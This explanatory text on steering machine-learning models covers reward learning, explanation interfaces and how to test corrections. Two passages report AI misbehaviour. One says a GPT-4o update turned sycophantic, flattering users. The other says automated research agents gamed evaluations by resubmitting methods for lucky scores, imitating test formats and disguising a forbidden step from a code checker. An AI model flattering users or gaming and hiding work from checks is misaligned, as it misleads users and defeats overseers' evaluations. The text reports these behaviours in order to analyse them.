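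With this change, a new group of 107 trainers did about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1. Robots with γ = 0.99 had also learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 that had learned to reach it reliably, 18 could still reach it from all ten tested cells off the best route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, compared with 1 of 14 robots with γ = 0.9 and none with lower factors. Some robots may have visited more of the ten cells in training, which would explain part of the difference in the first test.

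The remedy worked partly because the grid was so small that the program could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per move. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated places near the robot, as larger tasks often require, success fell sharply. Places the robot had visited gained value because people had rewarded it there, while the values of other places stayed at zero. Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and the continuing task for research.

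Giving only negative rewards would also stop the circling. If the trainer subtracted 1 from every reward in the example, circling would be worth −5 and reaching the goal 0. But the agent would then favour anything that ends the episode, including falling into a nearby pit, because that stops the negative rewards.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

When a chat model learns to please its raters, the failure is harder to notice than when a robot walks in circles, because pleasing people looks like success.

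On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

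OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score is added with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 1.06 to 0.87. If the weight rises to 0.8 and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 1.32 to 1.16.

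The tests before release missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users in a trial liked it. Such trials used thumbs ratings among their measures, which favoured a model trained to earn thumbs-ups. A separate measure, such as whether the model pointed out flaws in a bad plan, would have been a better check.

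By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, so they describe only what OpenAI intended to do.

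The evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes results from retraining the model without the ratings, which would be the most direct test.

### Later evidence on user ratings

A reward based on ratings can teach a model behaviour that nobody wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to earn "love" reactions from users. Users often give these at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and 2.8% with stronger training. Sometimes it said goodbye to a user who had only typed "ok". The researchers suggest keeping a separate helpfulness score high while training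 for love reactions, instead of adding the two scores together.

Nie and colleagues also tried to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They used predictions of thumbs-ups, and of whether the user would keep chatting, only to select example replies for training. They write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question. Seven of the eight models they released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long trials. Higher engagement was the aim, but it doesn't show that users were better off, since people may also keep talking to a model that flatters them.

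Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the common explanation that people prefer agreement. They took three collections of human choices between replies and had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user. In 92% of 299 cases, the model's judgement of whether a reply's agreement was inappropriate matched that of most human graders. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

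| User's claim | HH-RLHF (paid workers imagining they were the user) | Chatbot Arena (real users) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and partly reflects cases where the user was right. This counts against the idea that human choices always teach flattery. But real users strongly preferred agreement with their invalid moral and interpersonal claims, and they are the group most like the people who rate replies in ChatGPT. The results therefore leave OpenAI's explanation plausible but don't test it directly. Choosing between two replies differs from giving one a thumbs up or down, which most people may do only when they feel strongly.

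Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. A team that removes thumbs ratings from its rewards should still test the model with its memory features on.

### Combining speech with a physical correction

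The cake trainers wanted to say more than a reward allowed. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets people explain a correction while they make it. The person takes the steering wheel and speaks instead of giving rewards, and the program works out what reward would explain both the steering and the words.

The car scores each possible path by adding up features, such as its distance from traffic cones and how well it keeps to its lane, each multiplied by a weight. If the driver steers away from a cone, this might raise the distance feature by 0.5 and lower the lane feature by 0.5. A program given only the steering may change both weights by those amounts and wrongly learn that keeping to the lane matters less.

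If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks the features that the words concern. It then suggests how much their weights should change and gives its confidence in each suggestion. QuickLAP combines the two corrections for each weight:

change in weight = (v × Δ + μ) / (1 + Λ × v)

Here Δ is how much the steering changes the feature, and μ is the change in its weight that the words suggest. v is large when the words are vague, and Λ is large when they don't concern this feature. Suppose μ is 2 for the cones and Λ is 1. With clear words (v = 0.25), the weight rises by 1.7, mostly because of what the driver said. With vague words (v = 4), it rises by 0.8, and speech and steering contribute equally. For the lane feature, with μ = 0, Λ = 100 and v = 4, the weight falls by only 0.005 instead of 0.5.

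Fifteen non-experts tried QuickLAP in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel. They watched the desired driving, corrected the car and then saw what it had learned. Each person also tried a version that learned only from steering and another that updated the weights only from speech, though the speech version's language model still received information about the steering. QuickLAP's weights were closer to the correct ones than those of the steering-only version (p = 0.04) or the speech-only version (p = 0.015), and people ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and collaborative than the steering-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

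In a smaller trial with 12 experts and a robot arm, speech alone had done about as well as the combination. The driving participants spoke less precisely. Some gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features, so QuickLAP had to get the missing information from their steering. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering toward it, and QuickLAP avoided the wrong update that steering alone would typically have caused.

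These results favour giving people both channels, though 15 people is a small sample and some of the p-values are only just below 0.05. Everyone also had to teach the same driving style, so the study doesn't show how well QuickLAP learns a person's own preferences. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds in the studies, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 40 to 80 metres before the correction took effect, and might already have passed the cones. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster software to bring the delay below one second.

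## Tools for experts and tools for novices

An engineer who edits the feature weights in a car's program needs a different kind of tool from a driver who corrects the car by turning its steering wheel, because the driver doesn't need to know that the weights exist. Chromik and Butz found the same division between experts and novices among explanation interfaces for controlling models. Tools for machine-learning experts mostly show numbers and plots. The expert works out what is wrong and changes the model in a separate program, usually the one where they wrote its training code. Tools for novices explain the model more explicitly, often in words, and put the controls for changing it on the same screen.

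An expert can change anything that code can change, but has to retrain the model and reload it into the explanation tool to see the effect. A novice sees the effect sooner but can make only the corrections that the tool's designers anticipated, and so can steer the model toward fewer behaviours. If the model relies on a misleading feature, a novice may therefore notice the fault but be unable to repair it.

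### A dip in a risk curve

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes a fault of this kind in a medical model. The predicted risk should have risen with a patient's blood glucose, but it dropped at the average value. Many patients had no glucose result, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, so this value was a poor indicator of a patient's health.

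The dip is visible in Prospector, a program for data scientists that draws a curve for each feature by a method called *partial dependence*. To find the height of the curve at a glucose value v, Prospector sets every patient's glucose to v, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the model's N predictions:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ pred(xᵢ with glucose set to v)

Suppose there are three patients. With everyone's glucose set to 100, the model predicts risks of 5%, 12% and 22%, which average 13%. At 120 it predicts 8%, 18% and 34%, which average 20%, so the curve rises. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on a formula like the spam filter's. But averaging can hide opposite changes in different patients. If one patient's risk rises from 10% to 30% while another's falls from 30% to 10%, the average stays at 20% and the curve is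 flat.

A larger example shows where the dip comes from. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from glucose alone, and 700 of its 1,000 training patients never had a glucose test. Of these 700, 4% later develop diabetes. Among the tested patients, 8% develop it at readings near 100, 10% near 110 and 13% near 120. The missing readings are filled in with the average, 110, which puts the 700 untested patients in the same group as 50 tested patients whose reading was 110. Of these 750 people, 33 develop diabetes, or 4.4%. The model learns a risk of 8% at 100, 4.4% at 110 and 13% at 120. A held-out test won't reveal the fault if its records have the same filled-in values.

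An expert could trace and repair it in five steps:

1. Look at the histogram below the curve, which shows how many patients have each value. A very tall bar at the average suggests that something other than biology put them there.
2. Form a hypothesis that predicts something. If the filled-in values cause the dip, the risk should rise when a patient's glucose moves away from the average in either direction.
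3. Test this on one patient. Prospector shows each feature as a slider and updates the prediction as the user drags it. Moving the glucose from 110 down to 100 raises the risk from 4.4% to 8%, although less glucose should be healthier.
4. Open the training code, add a feature that records whether the patient had a test, and retrain the model.
5. Load the new model and redraw the curve for tested patients only. If it still dips at 110, the hypothesis was wrong or incomplete.

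The third step is a *counterfactual* change, a "what if" that alters one patient's record but not the model. Prospector can also suggest the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, and it blocks values known to be impossible. Errors in the model can make these suggestions wrong. With the fault in place, Prospector could suggest raising a patient's glucose from 100 to 110 to lower their predicted risk.

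Prospector is an expert tool in Chromik and Butz's sense because step four happens outside it. Krause, Perer and Ng (2016), in *Interacting with Predictions*, evaluated the program in a case study with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes. One team's experience can show that such a tool fits into real work, but not how much faster the team found faults than it would have with ordinary plots.

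### House prices in Gamut

In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) started from the questions people ask about models. They interviewed nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners and identified six capabilities that an explanation interface should have.

| Capability | Example, for a model of house prices |
|---|---|
| Explain one prediction | Which features led to a price of $250,000? |
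| Compare predictions | What sets these five houses and their prices apart? |
| Ask "what if" | What would one more bedroom add? |
| Find similar cases | Which other houses have similar features or prices? |
| Find unreliable regions | Does a price of $400,000 for a new house mean anything if most training houses were older and cheaper? |
| Rank the features | Does it make sense that floor area, age and location matter most? |

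Gamut supports these on generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Hohman and colleagues chose them partly because partial dependence assumes that features vary independently. To estimate the effect of floor area, for example, partial dependence might set a one-room house's area to 300 square metres and include that prediction in its average. A generalized additive model already contains its curves, so Gamut doesn't have to estimate them this way.

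Beside the curves, Gamut shows how each feature of a house raises or lowers its predicted price, so users can see differences between houses with similar predictions. In one comparison, the model valued two houses at $190,606 and $188,620. The first had a quality rating of 8, which added $22,295, and the second had a rating of 6, which subtracted $14,340. The other features offset all but $1,986 of that $36,635 difference.

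Twelve data scientists at a large technology company each explored two models with Gamut in a 90-minute session. All of them could answer both their own questions and the prepared ones. They also used the explanations to confirm what they already believed about the data, and Hohman and colleagues report that the participants were eager to rationalise an explanation without first asking whether it was correct. A data scientist could easily make this mistake with the glucose dip, accepting it as a discovery about diabetes because an average reading sounds normal and therefore healthy.

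The study is better evidence about how people explore a model than about how well they repair one. The prepared questions made use of Gamut's capabilities, the study did not compare Gamut with another tool, and participants could not change the models. The more expert participants asked for a way to remove a feature from a model and see how much worse the model became, which would have been a first step toward testing a repair.

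Even these professionals, half of whom had only a year's experience of machine learning, worked in different ways. The less experienced tended to look at explanations of single predictions, the more experienced used the curves more often, and the most expert moved easily between the two. One noticed that many small contributions, which people usually ignore, sometimes added up to a substantial part of a house's price.

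### Controls for people who don't write code

Chromik and Butz's review includes the criminal-justice interface mentioned earlier, by Yu and colleagues (2020), among its tools for novices. Along with the threshold control, the interface has written explanations and an interactive *confusion matrix*, a table that counts each combination of prediction and outcome.

To see what such a table can show, suppose a model labels 100 defendants in each of two districts as high or low risk, and a court later checks who was rearrested.

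| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 36 | 12 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 24 | 8 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 8 | 16 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 32 | 64 |

In both districts, 60% of the people labelled high risk were rearrested, as were 20% of those labelled low risk, so the labels mean the same in each. But among people who were not rearrested, the model had labelled 43% as high risk in District A and only 11% in District B. Raising District A's threshold would reduce its false alarms, but a high-risk label would then mean a higher chance of rearrest there than in District B, and the model would miss more people in District A who went on to be rearrested. As long as the model makes mistakes and the districts' rearrest rates differ, no thresholds can equalise the meaning of the label and both error rates. A slider lets people see how these goals conflict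 and choose which to prioritise without reading code.

The same slider can't repair the glucose model. A tested patient with a reading of 110 has a 10% risk and an untested patient has a 4% risk, but the model gives both 4.4%, so no threshold can separate them. A nurse using this tool might notice that something is wrong but couldn't fix it.

Tools that let novices supply examples can fix some of these faults. Ishibashi and colleagues (2020) built one for training a program to recognise sounds. People can glance at a hundred photographs in seconds but have to listen to recordings one at a time, so pictures of sounds can save a lot of work. According to Chromik and Butz, the tool combines *spectrograms*, which plot the pitches in a recording over time, with thumbnails that show what the sound is.

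Suppose all the dog barks in the training set come from a busy street, and the program learns to recognise the hum of traffic. The thumbnails would show dogs, as the user expects. The spectrograms would show a steady low band in every bark, but the user would have to know that this band isn't part of the bark. They could then easily fix the problem by adding barks recorded indoors and street noise without a dog.

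Teachable Machine, a Google website, lets people train a model and correct it. They record examples of each class with a webcam or microphone, press a button to train the model, and watch its predictions change as they move or make sounds. Because they can test it immediately in a new situation, they may discover by accident that it uses the background to tell the classes apart. They probably won't notice this if they test it only where they recorded the examples.

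*No-code* platforms let people train models on their own tables of data through menus. They give novices far more control than a slider does, but most do little to help them understand the result. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added explanatory plots of the kind experts use to one of these platforms, DashAI. The plots include partial dependence curves, a ranking of features by how much worse the model performs when each feature's values are shuffled, and a breakdown of single predictions into contributions from each feature.

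Ten novices and ten experts tried the explanations in sessions of about an hour. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each explanation task, and the hardest task was to produce and analyse the breakdown of a single prediction. Novices rated the explanations higher than experts did, though with only 20 people the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of missing detail. Abarca and colleagues don't give separate completion rates for the two groups, and a novice could rate an explanation highly without having read its curve correctly.

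### Reading more than an explanation contains

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They saw three explanations for one applicant:

- *Contributions*: how much each feature had added to or taken from the score.
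- *A counterfactual*: the smallest changes that would raise the score to a given level.
- *Single-case curves*: how the applicant's score would change with each feature. These are partial dependence curves for one person instead of an average.

None of the three explanations contained the answers to all the researchers' questions. Participants usually read correctly what an explanation did show, but when it lacked the answer, they seldom noticed. Instead, they made one up from assumptions about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in the smallest change had mattered most for the current score. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its curve. Four thought a negative contribution showed how to change the feature, and one of them said that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we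 need to increase them".

This last mistake can send a correction in the wrong direction. Suppose an applicant scores 31 and wants 50, and their five existing loans took 4 points off the score. If the applicant takes out more loans and the curve slopes downward from five, the score might fall to 26, widening the gap from 19 points to 24. In the control loop, that is a gain of about −0.26, and a loop with a negative gain moves further from its target with every correction, however small. The applicant could have found the right direction by looking at the curve, but not from the contribution alone.

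Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. Participants tended to settle on one favourite and treat the others as confirmation, or ignore those that disagreed. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation had the same problem, because it never told people why their earlier reading was wrong. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains such mistakes. If someone asks which feature matters most while looking at a curve, it explains that the curve doesn't show this and displays the contributions instead.

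They tested this online with 316 people, most of whom reported little knowledge of AI. Participants practised on two applicants and then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants chose that answer.

| Support during practice | With contributions | With single-case curves | Average time for the study |
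|---|---|---|---|
| A brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% | 10.1 minutes |
| A chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% | 15.7 minutes |
| A chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% | 16.2 minutes |

Most of the improvement is probably real, and not just a habit of saying "cannot tell" more often, because accuracy on questions with an answer also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% for contributions. Some of the gain over the brief note may come from extra practice, since people in the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions. Extra practice can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, which took almost the same time. Even with the better chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, and they took the test immediately after practising.

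Experts make similar mistakes. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models. Chromik and Butz conclude more narrowly from the same study that the static displays of popular tools make it harder for experts to control a model. Interactivity may help, but the Gamut participants used a highly interactive tool and still didn't question what they saw. A better safeguard is to write down what an explanation implies and test it, as in the third step of the glucose example.

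### Physicians, nurses and other subject experts

A physician with no training in machine learning is a novice in Chromik and Butz's scheme, but may be the only person involved who knows that the glucose curve is wrong. The data scientist may not know what the curve should look like but knows how the gaps in the records were filled with the average, and repairing the fault requires both kinds of knowledge.

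Giving the physician stronger controls could make things worse. With a program such as GAM Changer, the physician could draw a straight line across the dip and raise the risk at 110 from 4.4% to 10%. The new figure would be right for the 50 patients who really have that reading. But the 700 untested patients also have 110 in their records, so the model would predict diabetes in 70 of them when only 28 will develop it. The new error would also be harder to spot than the old one, because the edited curve looks medically sensible.

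Subject experts can also trust explanations too readily. Hohman and colleagues cite a study in which a fraud-detection team used two explanation tools at work. The tools often gave very different explanations, but the team's experts didn't notice and were eager to trust whichever explanation they saw. Their knowledge of fraud evidently didn't help them judge whether an explanation described the model accurately.

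*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 papers, treats adapting to different types of user as one of two key requirements for these interfaces, alongside interactivity. When adapting a tool for steering a model, it helps to ask what the user knows, how much harm a wrong change could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Job titles are a poor substitute for these questions, which the table applies to six cases.

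| Who makes the change | Stakes | Cost of a wrong change | Can they undo it? | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist training a webcam toy | Low | A wrong prediction on the screen | Yes, at once | Examples and live predictions |
| Someone correcting their own spam filter | Moderate | A missed email | Yes, if the filter keeps junk mail | Labels and a threshold, with a preview of which emails will move |
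| A data scientist tuning an experimental model | Low | Wasted computing time | Yes, from a checkpoint | Plots, code and full control |
| A physician or nurse who doesn't program | High | A missed illness or needless treatment | The setting, but not the harm | Explanations in medical terms, and a way to send proposed changes to a data scientist for testing |
| A data scientist without medical training | High | A missed illness or needless treatment | The setting, but not the harm | Plots and code, with a physician's approval before use |
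| Someone with both kinds of training | High | A missed illness or needless treatment | The setting, but not the harm | Full control, with a log and a second reviewer |

Undoing a change to a threshold doesn't help the patients whom the model missed in the meantime. In the last three cases, the change should therefore pass a test on held-out data before it affects anyone. The physician would have to describe the problem ("risk shouldn't fall at 110") without specifying a fix, because the obvious fix was harmful.

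*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a review of 48 studies, reports that people consider interactive explanations more useful, and that these explanations improve how well people and AI perform together but take people longer to use. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. Performing well with a model's help is a different skill from improving the model, so the performance gain may not carry over to steering.

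Whether the time is well spent depends on how serious the mistakes are. Suppose interactive explanations reduce a physician's wrong decisions from 12% to 10% and add a minute to each case. The physician then spends an extra 50 minutes for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if the mistake is a missed cancer, but few people would spend 50 minutes to keep one newsletter out of their junk folder.

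### Automated researchers

An expert tool shows numbers to someone who then forms a hypothesis and changes the code. For some faults, software can now do that person's work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, with which two of the three are affiliated. The agents worked on ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, and following instructions hidden in a document.

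Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. Another program checked the agent's code against the rules. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator returned scores on three to five tests. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

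For each test, the score was the share of the original error that training had removed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The gap is the distance from the baseline, which is the untrained model's score, to a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of it. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over all the tests, so repairing one symptom and ignoring the others was pointless. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scored zero, while one that closed 40% on all three scored 40%. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

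For all ten faults, the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Methods chosen partly by that test also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial. In one comparison on false agreement, the full system closed 29% of the gap and a version without the survey of earlier research closed 21%, though each figure comes from a single run.

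Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after running for an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. The researchers earned $150 an hour and had up to eight hours each.

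Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted one idea and never saw its score, while the agents could see their results, revise and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Even if 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level by chance. And on three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero, so the best one was easy to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The results show how much an agent can gain from many quick corrections, but not that it has better ideas than a researcher who can make just as many.

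Another experiment compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both also drew on a survey of published research, so the result shows only that one more human idea made no measurable difference, not that human ideas were useless.

Software that takes the expert's role can also game the signals that guide it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a test's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step from the program that checked the code. Chen and colleagues report no methods from these 39 attempts. The true number may be higher, because the monitor used the same language model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots.

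In a final experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions and reached 65% on a combined measure of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising for that measure, whereas Anthropic's training also had to address other problems.

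The agents took over choosing the corrections, while people still set the target by choosing the faults and the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on AI safety may fail here, because many of its tasks are too vague for anyone to supervise reliably. The work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and everyone would believe that the model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly to avoid this problem, and they acknowledge that their results may not extend to research without such tests. Their checks also had gaps. For example, a method that made a model worse at translation could have passed all of them.

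## Judging whether the steering worked

A separate evaluator scored every method the automated researchers tried, so they could not grade their own work. Someone steering a spam filter or a support assistant usually has no such evaluator. They conclude that the model has improved when they see it handle the corrected cases properly, though the same corrections may have made it worse on cases they never looked at, or the control they used may do nothing.

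### A test procedure

A fair test takes some preparation before the first correction:

1. Write down the target and the properties that must not change, with a tolerance for each.
2. Set aside two groups of cases that the model won't train on: a *development set* to check after every round, and a held-out test that stays closed until the end.
3. Record a baseline by running the unsteered model on the development set.
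4. Steer the model, check the development set after each round, and save a copy of every version.
5. Stop by a rule chosen in advance, such as an hour of work or three rounds without a better development score. Keep the version with the best score, which may not be the last one.
6. Run the held-out test once, on three models: the steered one, the unsteered one, and one with a simpler correction that took no longer to make.

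The comparison includes the simpler correction because almost any work on a neglected model improves it. If an hour of editing word weights does no better than five minutes of adjusting the threshold, the hour was wasted. For the shop's support assistant, the simpler correction might be one extra sentence in the prompt.

Someone without a stopping rule can keep correcting the model until chance produces a good score, then stop. If the score levels off far from the target, more rounds of this kind of correction may never reach it.

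The properties that must not change also need enough test cases, because steering methods such as changing a network's activations can alter traits that seem unrelated to the target. Suppose the assistant includes the battery warning in all 30 test replies about batteries. It could still omit the warning almost 10% of the time, because a model that includes it 90.5% of the time has a 5% chance of including it in all 30. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 replies.

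People grading the replies should see steered and unsteered ones mixed together, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, the staff who made the corrections will know which replies reflect their own work and may grade them more favourably.

### Four edits to a spam filter

Suppose a spam filter gets 10% of emails wrong, and its user wants less spam in the inbox. In a development set of 200 emails, the user notices that the word "invoice" appears in three spam emails that reached the inbox and in no wanted emails. The user raises the word's weight until every email containing it goes to junk, then does the same with three other words. Lowering the decision threshold a little would be simpler.

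| | Unsteered | Four word edits | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set (200): spam in the inbox | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Development set: wanted mail in junk | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Held-out test (1,000): spam in the inbox | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| Held-out test: wanted mail in junk | 40 | 100 | 50 |

The word edits halved the errors on the development set, from 20 to 10, but raised them on the held-out test, from 100 to 140. In the test, the edits kept a third of the spam out of the inbox, as the user wanted, but also sent 60 more wanted emails to junk. The lower threshold removed nearly as much spam and sent only 10 more wanted emails to junk.

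The edits failed because of how the user chose the words. Each of the four occurs in about 15 of every 1,000 wanted emails. Such a word has about a 5% chance (0.985^200) of appearing in none of 200 wanted emails, so someone who looks through 100 such words will find about five that seem perfectly safe. The user picked the four words because they looked safe in the development set, so that set could no longer show whether they were safe.

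To check whether chance could explain the held-out results, the user counts only the emails that the two models classify differently. Suppose a correction fixes F emails and breaks B. If it made no difference overall, each changed email would be as likely to be a fix as a new mistake, and F − B would typically be about √(F + B) away from zero. The word edits fixed 20 emails and broke 60. The difference of 40 is 4.5 times √80, so the edits almost certainly made the model worse. The lower threshold fixed 18 and broke 10. That difference of 8 is only 1.5 times √28, so the user can't yet be confident that the new threshold is better than the old one. If the same proportions held, the difference would reach twice its typical chance size with about 1,750 held-out emails.

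### Removing words from a film-review classifier

People with some training in machine learning can make the same mistake. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) found this in a study of 25 students and researchers who had taken a course in the subject or built models themselves. Each participant worked on a classifier that had learned from 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It was a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, and it started with about 6,460 features, each a single word or a phrase of two or three words.

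The program showed participants the 56 features that revealed most about whether a review was positive, one at a time. It displayed ten snippets of reviews beside each feature, along with the model's scores on 100 development reviews with and without that feature. Participants kept or removed each feature, and the program retrained the model after each removal. On average, they removed 28 of the 56. Wu and colleagues then tested the models on 2,500 other reviews. The table gives the average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

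| | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 held-out reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants could see only the development scores, so to them the edits appeared to be improving the model. Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the held-out reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but some of their other figures suggest a clearer decline. They give the average change as −0.011 and its standard deviation as 0.019, which for 25 people implies a standard error of about 0.004 and puts the average nearly three standard errors below zero. These results are hard to reconcile, but either way the edits didn't help.

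The development scores were a poor guide to the effect of removing a single word. Removing one of the thousands of features typically appeared to change the score by 0.04 or 0.05, but much of that was probably noise, because 100 reviews is a small sample and a random forest comes out slightly different each time it is retrained.

Participants seem to have sensed this. They rated the scores' importance at only 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for their own sense of how positive or negative a word was. The scores supported removing about 26 of the 56 features, and participants removed 55% of those and 47% of the rest, so they hardly followed the scores. But their own judgement was no better. Wu and colleagues could find nothing that distinguished the people whose final model improved from those whose model didn't. Even when the final model improved, held-out scores went up and down along the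 way, which is a good reason to save every version.

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to check whether other settings would have changed the outcome. A program edited features, guided by the development score, the emotional strength of the words, or a mixture of the two, and stopped after rejecting 1,000 edits in a row. None of these methods reliably improved held-out scores on average. Editing helped slightly with 500 labelled examples but did slight harm with 5,000. The word edits in EluciDebug and the advice on terms in LIMEADE also seemed most useful when labels were scarce.

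Wu and colleagues tested one kind of correction, keeping or removing words, on simple text classifiers, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming interactive machine learning fails. Participants had no stake in the task and saw no explanation of how the model used each word. The 56 features were also the most informative, so removing half of them was always risky. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would contribute more by checking the training data and studying groups of errors. They also suggest treating each edit as uncertain evidence that the program can weigh against the data, instead of as a command.

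### What people think of a model they have corrected

Users who never run a test still form an opinion of whether the model is improving, and correcting it can change that opinion. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 online workers checked the output of a supposed face detector over three rounds of 30 images each. The researchers had drawn the detector's boxes themselves, and every participant saw mistakes on 18 of the 90 images. The detector's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

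Within each of these groups, some people only marked each image as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from their corrections. The people who corrected boxes thought the detector was less accurate and trusted it less (both p < 0.01), whether its accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The effect was modest and accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in people's accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it easier to remember than an image that needed no work.

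People's impressions had some value. Those who saw accuracy rise by 20 points reported more improvement in the detector than the other groups did. But a person steering a model is often looking for a change of only two or three points, and a bias like this can hide a change that small.

The experiment could not show what caused the drop in trust, because the people who corrected boxes had also heard that the system was learning. They may have rated it lower because they were disappointed that it didn't improve as fast as they expected. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these effects by varying both whether people corrected boxes and whether they believed the detector was learning, while keeping its accuracy at 80% throughout.

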